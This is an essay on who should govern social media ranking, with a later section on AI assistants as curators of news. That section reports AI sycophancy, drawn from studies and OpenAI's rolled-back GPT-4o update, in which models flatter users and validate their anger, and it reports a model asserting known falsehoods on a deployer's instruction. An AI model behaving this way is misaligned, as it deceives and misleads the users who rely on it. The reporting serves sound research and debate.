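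Effects on others are also a difficulty for Johnson and Kertai's submission to an inquiry into radicalisation. Someone drawn to extremist videos is unlikely to use a new setting to filter them out.

But an appeal to harm can justify too much. Almost any political post might change a vote, and a government could describe criticism of itself as a danger to public order. Mill's own example of a limit on speech was narrow. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A feed that finds the angriest readers and shows them the accusation falls somewhere between these two cases.

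The field experiments found that ranking has small effects on hostility, which supports mild limits, such as moving a post from first place to fourth, better than severe ones. In the Twitter audit, breaking ties against hostile tweets had no measurable downside for readers. Preventing harm to others doesn't justify anyone else choosing between the pottery and the firefighters for Ruth, so that decision remains hers.

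### What would give someone the right to decide

Even a justified limit must be set by someone entitled to set it. Lazar imagines an AI that governs all public communication flawlessly, protecting everyone's rights and distributing attention fairly. People could still ask what gave it the right to rule. Lazar therefore asks separately whether power serves the right ends, whether the right people hold it, and whether they use it in the right way.

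Platforms cannot avoid these questions by declining to govern, since even a chronological feed favours some speakers. When speaking is easy, attention is scarce, and whoever ranks the posts distributes it. Lazar treats this as a problem of justice for speakers as well as readers. Speakers should have a fair opportunity to find an audience, much as candidates should have a fair opportunity to get a job. The tenants in the newspaper's investigation have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on Ruth's mood.

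The table compares the main candidates on five common grounds for authority.

| Who decides | Consent | Expertise | Fair procedure | Accountability | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Only their own | Their own interests | None needed for private choices | To nobody | Others cannot escape the effects |
| Raters from opposed groups | Users accept the platform's terms | What each side will accept | Published rules, the same for every post | Outsiders can check the results | Hard, because contacts stay behind |
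| Public broadcaster's editors | Indirect, through parliament | News and sources | Published standards | Board and regulator | Easy |
| Platform owner | Users accept the terms | Users' behaviour | The owner can change the rules at will | Investors and, in part, regulators | Hard, because contacts stay behind |
| Ministers | Through elections | Varies | Laws and courts limit them | Voters and courts | Very hard |
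| Citizens' assembly | None directly, but members resemble the public | What members learn in a few days | Random selection and balanced briefings | Ends when the assembly disbands | Depends on who adopts its advice |

The user's own judgment works best as the standard on private matters and worst on public ones, where the effects fall on other people who haven't consented and have no way to object. Judgments by raters from opposed groups work better on public matters, though someone else has chosen which division between groups matters.

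Platform owners have the most power and a weak claim to it. Lazar gives several reasons why users' agreement to the terms isn't enough to justify that power. A person who refuses the terms loses access to the people who stayed and gains no say over the rules. The platform also affects people who never joined. Even if every user agreed, a society has an interest in setting the terms of its own public debate. Owners are also not always neutral between political parties. *Civic Information Architecture* (2026) describes Truth Social and X as explicitly associated with political actors.

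Companies in the United States also argue that ranking is their own speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), they challenged state laws on content moderation for violating their freedom of expression. According to *First Amendment Governance*, the Supreme Court called a "well-functioning sphere of expression" critically important. But the Court also said a government may not interfere with private speakers merely to improve the balance of views. Lazar rejects the companies' argument on moral grounds, because someone who sets the rules for how other people deal with one another cannot treat those rules as mere self-expression.

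Giving the job to ministers would also be dangerous, because states are the most powerful bodies that the public must hold to account through debate. If a democracy takes such control, authoritarian governments are likely to be encouraged to claim it too. Lazar proposes that elected governments set a broad mandate and leave daily decisions to either independent public platforms or private ones with different incentives. Until that happens, a company that sincerely pursues the right ends may have provisional authority because it is competent and nobody else can do the job.

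A broad mandate would still leave the operator with hard choices. Lazar wants platforms to promote tolerance among citizens and help them hold the powerful to account. The attack on the minister may serve accountability at the expense of tolerance. Lazar accepts that perfect neutrality is impossible and that democratic authorisation has to make up for this, but a parliament cannot vote on every post.

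### Limits that leave most choices to the user

One way to divide authority is to let users choose their feeds above a public floor, a minimum that every feed must meet. Suppose Ruth picks the engagement ranking, and a rule keeps attacks on political opponents out of the first three places. She sees the rescue story, the pottery video and the investigation before the attack. She loses very little, since she can scroll to the fourth post. Somebody still has to define an attack, and a careless definition would cover the investigation too. But a parliament or regulator can debate one published rule more easily than sixty weights that change every few months.

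A floor could also reserve a place for public-interest news, as the British proposals might. That is harder to justify than a limit on attacks, because someone has to decide what people ought to know.

Another arrangement would apply bridging only to contested civic posts and leave the rest to the user. Ruth would get her pottery posts without needing landlords' approval. Of the three civic posts, the explainer would score 5, the investigation 4 and the attack 1. The investigation ranks below the explainer because landlords' sympathisers dislike it, just as one side's dislike can keep an accurate Community Note hidden. A platform could reduce this problem by using bridging only to choose among posts on the same subject, not to decide how much attention the subject gets. It would still need to define "contested", and people who benefit from silence on an issue have a reason to make it contested.

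A public floor combined with user choice seems the easier of the two to defend. It overrules users only where their choices affect others, and people can see the rule and campaign to change it. One way to write such a rule without leaving it to owners or ministers is a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who study a question, debate it and make recommendations.

If the members vote, a larger panel is more likely to reflect the public's view. If 45% of the public favours a rule, a random panel of 45 people has about a one-in-four chance of containing a majority for it, while a panel of 447 has less than a one-in-fifty chance. However, smaller groups can study a question for longer. Selection also isn't fully random, because people can refuse. For each of Canada's first two assemblies on online speech, the organisers sent 12,500 invitations and just over 600 people volunteered.

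### What citizens decided, and who acted on it

In 2022 Meta tried this method to decide what to do about misleading climate posts that contain no claim fact-checkers can debunk. The Behavioural Insights Team ran three assemblies, which brought together more than 250 Facebook users from five countries for three days. The participants' first choice, which Mill would have shared, was to inform users, for example with warnings or labels. They generally opposed overruling users by showing the posts to fewer people, because they thought this would reduce discussion of the subject.

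Meta chose the question and the range of answers, and the organisers didn't tell participants how well each option was likely to work. When asked what it had done with the results, Meta listed measures such as a tool for linking to trusted climate information in comments. These measures fit the participants' first choice, but Meta described them as part of efforts already under way, so the assemblies' influence is hard to judge.

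A much larger forum on bullying in virtual reality followed in December 2022. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which worked on it with Meta, counted more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. Meta says the forum contributed directly to one new feature, "mute assist", which uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds.

Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) presented the forums as "a new method for making decisions". Meta now describes them more modestly, saying they "inform" its products and policies. The later forums on Meta's list concern generative AI and AI agents, and their samples fell from 1,545 people in 2023 to 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025. None since the climate pilots has been about how to rank a feed. Lazar warns of "participation theater", in which a platform advertises its democratic intentions but keeps control of the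 agenda and what happens afterwards. Meta's forums fit that description fairly well, even if the discussions were good.

Canada's assemblies addressed the government instead. Ninety people took part in three assemblies between 2020 and 2022 and made over 70 recommendations, according to their chair, MacLeod, in *Putting People at the Table*. The last assembly, with 45 members, criticised systems that amplify content for profit regardless of the effects on society. The Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression's *Final Report 2022-2023* (2022) recommended both an independent regulator with the power to examine platforms' algorithms and more control for users over what they see. Its members evidently thought the two were compatible. MacLeod says that many of the recommendations went into an online harms bill, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

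Taiwan went from discussion to law much faster. In March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that some wanted platforms to develop their own standards, while others wanted heavy fines and the power to suspend harmful systems. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says more than 85% were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it. Parliament passed a law on digital signatures in May and one against fraud in July. Citing official sources, Tang says investment scams using deepfakes fell by more than 94% in 2025.

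The assembly probably deserves only part of the credit, because the government was already drafting the fraud law. People also disagree about how well the law works. In May 2025 Taiwan fined Meta NT$1 million (about US$33,000) for failing to disclose who had commissioned and paid for two advertisements (Focus Taiwan, *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act*, 2025). A critic quoted by the Taipei Times (2025) complained that 90% of online scam messages came from Facebook, and the new digital minister replied that Meta had complied with the law in the other cases.

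Still, Taiwan's companies have a legal duty and face a fine for breaching it, whereas Meta could have ignored its own forums without penalty. Fraud is also an easier subject than political outrage, since hardly anyone defends fake investment ads. A similar assembly might have found it much harder to agree where the attack on the minister belongs in Ruth's feed.

The European Union has just finished a broader citizens' panel. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that about 150 randomly selected citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on 22 November 2026, after discussing subjects that included safe social media and the integrity of information. Unlike Meta's forums, the Commission can propose laws that bind every large platform in Europe, but it doesn't have to adopt the panel's recommendations.

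## Whether the same problem arises with AI assistants

Instead of opening a feed, Ruth could learn about the eviction bill by asking an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These conversational systems, built on large language models, answer questions and carry out tasks. Suppose she asks what the bill would do. Hundreds of articles, speeches and studies bear on the question, and the assistant replies in 150 words. It has drawn on a few sources, passed on a few facts, and called the bill either a protection for tenants or a restriction on landlords.

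An assistant that answers a question may also be curating what the user learns. How much it curates depends on the question. If someone asks for the date of the vote, the assistant has almost nothing to select, since there is one right answer. It has much more to select when it answers Ruth's question, and nearly as much as a feed does when someone asks "What's in the news today?"

### How many people get news from assistants

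Worldwide, 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call a chatbot their main source of news. Use for news isn't rising in the UK or the United States, according to Press Gazette.

These figures leave out much of what people learn from AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, and 57% had seen an AI-written answer in a search engine. Many of those searches were presumably about recipes, but someone who asks why rents are rising may form a view about housing policy without thinking of the answer as news.

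People also ask assistants for editorial judgments. The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Only 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, but much of that gap exists because few people use chatbots for news. In the countries where the institute asked about clicking, 9% use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of these users say they click through regularly, while the rest mostly rely on the assistant's version.

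Most people don't choose assistants for their accuracy. In Simon's survey, 64% of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using them, and 21% said the information was more reliable than elsewhere. So a company can't infer from heavy use that its assistant's answers are good, just as a platform can't infer from viewing time that its content is good.

### Selecting without a question

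Some AI assistants choose information for users without being asked a question. In September 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse for subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. Overnight, Pulse uses past chats and, with permission, the user's email and calendar to pick subjects that might interest them. It researches these subjects and presents the results in the morning as a short set of cards. Users can request subjects and rate the cards.

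Pulse is a recommender system that also writes the items it recommends. A feed can show Ruth only posts that somebody has published, whereas Pulse can write a card about evictions in her street, in whatever tone suits her. OpenAI designed Pulse to stop after a few cards, which removes the endless scrolling but doesn't settle which cards it should show.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An assistant with access to the web typically answers a question about current events in three steps:

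1. It turns the question into search queries and retrieves some pages. A publisher that blocks the company's software may not appear at all.
2. It picks out passages that seem relevant.
3. It writes an answer, which involves deciding what comes first, what to leave out and how confident to sound.

The developer influences all three steps through training and through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives with the user's question.

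To train an assistant, developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The people who compare answers have much the same role as the people who click on posts, and their choices have similar weaknesses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that an answer was more likely to win such a comparison if it matched the user's views. The resulting tendency to tell users what pleases them, at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is called sycophancy.

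A slight preference among raters can become a nearly universal habit. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to give a pleasing reply or a frank one, and 60% of raters prefer the pleasing one, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a standard version of the method, training to completion multiplies the odds of the pleasing reply by

1.5^(1/β)

where β is a number that determines how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. If β is 1, the assistant gives the pleasing reply 60% of the time, in line with the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives the pleasing reply 98% of the time. Four in ten raters wanted the frank reply, and hardly any user gets it.

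### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several signals when training its models, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the assistant's behaviour, much as the weights for likes and replies shape a feed. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

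Suppose Ruth called her brother, who rents out flats, a parasite at a family dinner, and now asks ChatGPT whether she was right. The scores in the table are invented, and so are the weights, because OpenAI doesn't publish its own.

| Reply | Main reward | Predicted thumbs-up | Total with weights 1 and 0.5 | Total with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You were right to stand up for tenants" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | **1.4** |
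| "You had a point, but the insult probably hurt him" | 0.8 | 0.5 | **1.05** | 1.3 |

Giving more weight to users' ratings can make a flattering reply score higher than another reply, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. OpenAI believes something like this happened when a new training signal based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

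OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch liked it, but some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment, finished releasing the update on 25 April, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its launch checks did not include a test for it.

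The expert testers were acting somewhat like editors, and OpenAI put user ratings ahead of their judgment. It has since promised to block a launch based on such judgments even when the numbers look good. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people came to regret being flattered, but those whom an assistant has persuaded that they were right may not.

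### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 11 models with human advice. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 cases in which forum users had judged that the writer behaved badly, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

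The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with either a sycophantic assistant or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who used the sycophantic assistant felt about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in quarrels where the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be at fault.

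The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took attempts at a neutral reply as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was to blame, and some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem if the forum's verdict can be trusted. All of the experiments measured what people intended to do after a single session, not what they later did.

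Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. They also often called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "honest". This is a problem for the view that a user's return shows more than a long session does. People may think carefully before returning and still choose badly, because the assistant has misled them about its own quality.

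An economist on a project described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy questions whether sycophancy is always harmful, since people may take advice better from a supportive friend. That is probably true of a supportive tone. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) distinguishes an assistant's warmth towards a user from its willingness to adopt the user's beliefs, and proposes that an assistant should ideally adapt only its warmth. Cheng and colleagues found that how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed what they had done, while a friendly tone made no significant difference. Ruth's assistant could therefore be kind to her and still mention her brother's feelings.

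### Scores for other models

Developers have replaced many of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, but it is hard to say how much less sycophantic the new ones are. Tests of sycophancy measure different things, so they rank the same models differently. ELEPHANT, a test by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, measures how much a model protects a user's self-image, which a test of agreement with false statements would miss.

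Newer models are not more honest in every respect. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It complied more often when a system prompt instructed it to assert something it knew to be false and the harm seemed low. In these cases, the assistant defers to the business that deployed it, and the user might never know.

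In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on a broader range of behaviour. They had each model talk with simulated users in 4,854 conversations and asked another language model to judge the results. The models showed desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time but avoided undesirable ones only 53.1%. They did well on emotional support and worst on helping users learn for themselves, where they avoided undesirable behaviours in 16.3% of evaluations.

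The researchers publish the scores as an "AI Nutrition Label", but the comparison with food has the same weakness here as it does for feeds. The models' ranking depends on how much weight each kind of behaviour is given. The scores also cover only what the models wrote to imaginary people and do not measure whether anyone ended up better informed.

### Telling an assistant what you want

Users of assistants can state their preferences far more precisely than users of most feeds can. In ChatGPT's custom instructions, available since 2023, Ruth could write, "Give me the strongest case against my view, and tell me when I'm being unfair." Facebook lets her ask for fewer posts about housing, but not for posts that correct her.

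However, the people who would benefit most from such an instruction may be the least likely to write it. Few people suspect that they need more criticism, and those who choose an assistant for its speed probably won't spend an evening configuring it. Anyone who doesn't write an instruction gets the developer's default.

Instructions can also make an assistant's answers more one-sided. Ruth could write, "I'm on the tenants' side, so leave out the landlords' arguments." If she wants help with a speech for her tenants' group, she has asked for a one-sided answer and knows that it is one-sided. But if she writes the instruction in January and asks a factual question about the bill in June, she may have forgotten why the answer contains no objections. The assistant could remind her that her instruction has excluded some of the evidence.

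Assistants often personalise their answers without being told to, because they remember earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. When an assistant adapts to Ruth's views because of what it remembers, she hasn't asked it to, just as she didn't ask for the attack on the minister by watching a similar one the day before.

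### Promises about users' long-term interests

Developers increasingly say they aim for something like reflective preference. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should behave. It rejects flattery and says Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, though it accepts reliance the person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, says the company doesn't measure success by time spent and pays more attention to whether people do what they came to do and whether they return.

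Platforms rarely make such explicit promises, and critics can hold the companies to these. But each company wrote its own, can revise them, and mostly judges for itself whether it has kept them. Measuring success by whether users return would also favour the flattering assistant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

An assistant could help people reflect in ways a feed can't. It could ask Ruth what she wants from her evening reading, explain how producers edit outrage clips, and present her brother's argument. But the order in which she learns these things may affect her conclusion, and the assistant would choose that order. If she then agrees with the assistant, neither she nor the developer can easily tell whether it helped her think or led her to its own view.

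### The Habermas Machine

Bridging needs people on opposing sides to judge the same text, which rarely happens when each of them talks to an assistant alone. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, solves this by putting people into groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works as follows:

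1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements of the group's common view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if the members had voted, and shows them the winner.
5. The members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised version in the same way.

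Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion.

Under the voting rule in step 4, a statement wins if it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. This is not bridging in the strict sense. Suppose three tenants rank a pro-tenant statement first, a compromise second and a pro-landlord statement last, and two landlords rank them in the opposite order. The pro-tenant statement wins by three votes to two against each of the others, although both landlords like it least. Bridging would favour the compromise, which nobody ranks last. The criticism in step 5 partly corrects for this. Tessler and colleagues found that the minority's criticisms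 influenced the revised statements more than the minority's size alone would predict.

The machine also cannot check facts, so a group that shares a mistake may receive a well-written statement of it. This matters less when people are deciding what they want, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, than when they are asking what a bill would do.

### Equal treatment, equal approval and accuracy

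A private conversation has no group to satisfy, so developers test whether their assistants treat political sides alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican policy. A grading model checks whether the assistant answers both requests in a pair equally willingly and thoroughly, and with equally good support. The method separately measures how often answers mention opposing views and how often the assistant refuses.

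Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides alike in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. But Sonnet 4.5 mentioned opposing views in only 28% of its answers, so an assistant can do well on the main score by writing an equally one-sided essay for anyone who asks. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, which is a reason to want outside tests as well. Anthropic also trains Claude on traits such as avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views.

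OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for five faults in single answers: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the assistant's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. Another model graded each answer for bias from 0 to 1. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

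The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political replies were biased.

Neither test measures what people on each side think of the answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) did so in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, by having about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought the answers leaned left. A developer could repeat this survey for every release to measure how opposing groups judge the same text. But a perceived slant isn't necessarily an error, since an accurate answer can favour one side.

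Suppose three good studies find that laws like the eviction bill reduce evictions, and one weak study finds no effect. Ruth asks whether the bill would work. The table gives invented approval rates for three answers.

| Answer | Tenant sympathisers approve | Landlord sympathisers approve | Space for each side | Reflects the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably, because the better studies find a reduction" | 90% | 40% | Unequal | Yes |
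| A paragraph on the studies for, and one on the study against | 60% | 70% | Equal | No, because it makes the weak study look as good as the others |
| "Experts disagree, and it depends on many factors" | 65% | 65% | Equal | Barely |

If the developer wants equal space, it should choose the second or third answer. If it wants the highest approval from the less satisfied side, it should choose the third. But Ruth would learn almost nothing from the third answer, and she would learn what the research found only from the first.

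The conflict is smaller for questions of value. No study could settle whether tenants' security matters more than landlords' freedom, so an assistant can set out both positions fairly without being less accurate. For factual questions, a better test of equal treatment is whether Ruth and her brother receive the same answer. If an assistant told her that the bill would work and told him that it wouldn't, it would please both of them, and it might do well in a survey where people on each side rated only the answers they had received.

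### Broadcasters' standards and governments' rules

Public broadcasters have tested AI assistants against their own editorial standards. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries ask ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The journalists assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

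A smaller BBC study, published in February 2025, had found significant problems in 51% of answers. The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of progress, because the larger study covered many more countries and languages. Both studies tested products that companies have since replaced. The journalists also had a stake in the result, since assistants compete with their employers for audiences. But anyone can check whether a cited article contains the claim attributed to it.

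The journalists chose the questions in this test, so it measured how well assistants answer someone who already wants to know about an issue. It could not measure whether assistants show people important news they haven't asked about, as a front page does. Tom, the cycling fan, won't ask about the eviction bill. An editor can put an explainer where he will see it, but an assistant that waits for questions can't, however accurate it is. Pulse could, if OpenAI decided that everyone should occasionally see something of public importance, but OpenAI would then need somebody to decide what is important.

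Governments have also begun to set standards for assistants' politics. In July 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that lets federal agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It sensibly allows developers to build in a partisan judgment if the user has asked for it or can readily see it. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so a president has decided a question on which a neutral assistant would presumably take no side. Truth-seeking and neutrality also conflict when the evidence favours one party.

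The order covers what the government buys, so it doesn't directly regulate the assistant that Ruth uses, though a company might prefer to build one model that satisfies every customer. China's 2023 rules go much further, requiring generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A government has the most obvious interest in what an assistant says about it, compared with the other bodies that might decide this.

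### Grok as a fact-checker on X

When a user on X tags Grok in a reply and asks whether a post is true, everyone who reads the thread sees the answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied about 1.67 million such requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity. When both bots judged the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one called the post true and the other false.

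In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with professional fact-checkers in about 55% of cases, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another in 64%. By this measure, Grok was less reliable than a second professional by about nine percentage points. The researchers also found that reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok.

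Grok replies within minutes, much sooner than most Community Notes appear, but nobody has to approve its reply first. It can also repeat the same mistake under thousands of posts before anyone corrects it.

Control over Grok is highly concentrated. In May 2025, its replies to unrelated posts began to include claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed its system prompt without permission. Editing a few lines of text could not have changed thousands of Community Notes in this way. People noticed within hours, mostly because Grok's replies were public. If an assistant had made the same claims in private conversations, each user would have seen only their own conversations.

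### What changes when one answer replaces a list

A more capable assistant would make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to summarize the eviction bill in 150 words. One accurate summary could lead with the families who would keep their homes, and another with the landlords who might stop renting out their properties. Choosing between them requires a judgment about what matters, as does choosing between two orderings of a feed. For most users, the developer makes that judgment, influenced partly by the raters it hires and the businesses it serves.

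Users can challenge that view more easily than they can challenge a feed's. Changing a feed by ignoring tempting posts takes patience, but Ruth can ask an assistant what her brother would say to its summary and get a reply in seconds. She can also ask for its sources, or for the same facts in a calmer tone. The Reuters Institute found that asking follow-up questions is the most common way of using chatbots for news, which suggests that people do use this ability to challenge answers, although a follow-up can just as easily invite the assistant to agree with the user.

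Omissions are harder to notice in an answer than in a feed. A feed that puts the attack on the minister first still has the explainer four posts down, but when an assistant leaves out the study that found no effect, nothing on the screen indicates that the study exists. Ruth could ask whether any research points the other way, but she would first have to suspect that some does.

Privacy also makes outside correction difficult. Community Notes works because many people see the same post and can object to it in the same place. No stranger can attach a note to Ruth's conversation, and the brother she is discussing can't give his side. Bridging can't cover an answer the assistant writes for Ruth alone, but it could still work for answers that many people receive. A developer could, for instance, ask panels of people with opposing views to rate its standard replies on contested subjects, and publish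 the results.

Researchers face a similar obstacle. They can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times from fake tenant and landlord accounts and compare the answers. This would show whether the assistant adapts facts to users' politics, but not what it told Ruth after months of conversations. Only she and the company can read those, unless she chooses to share them, as the volunteers in the browser experiments shared their feeds.
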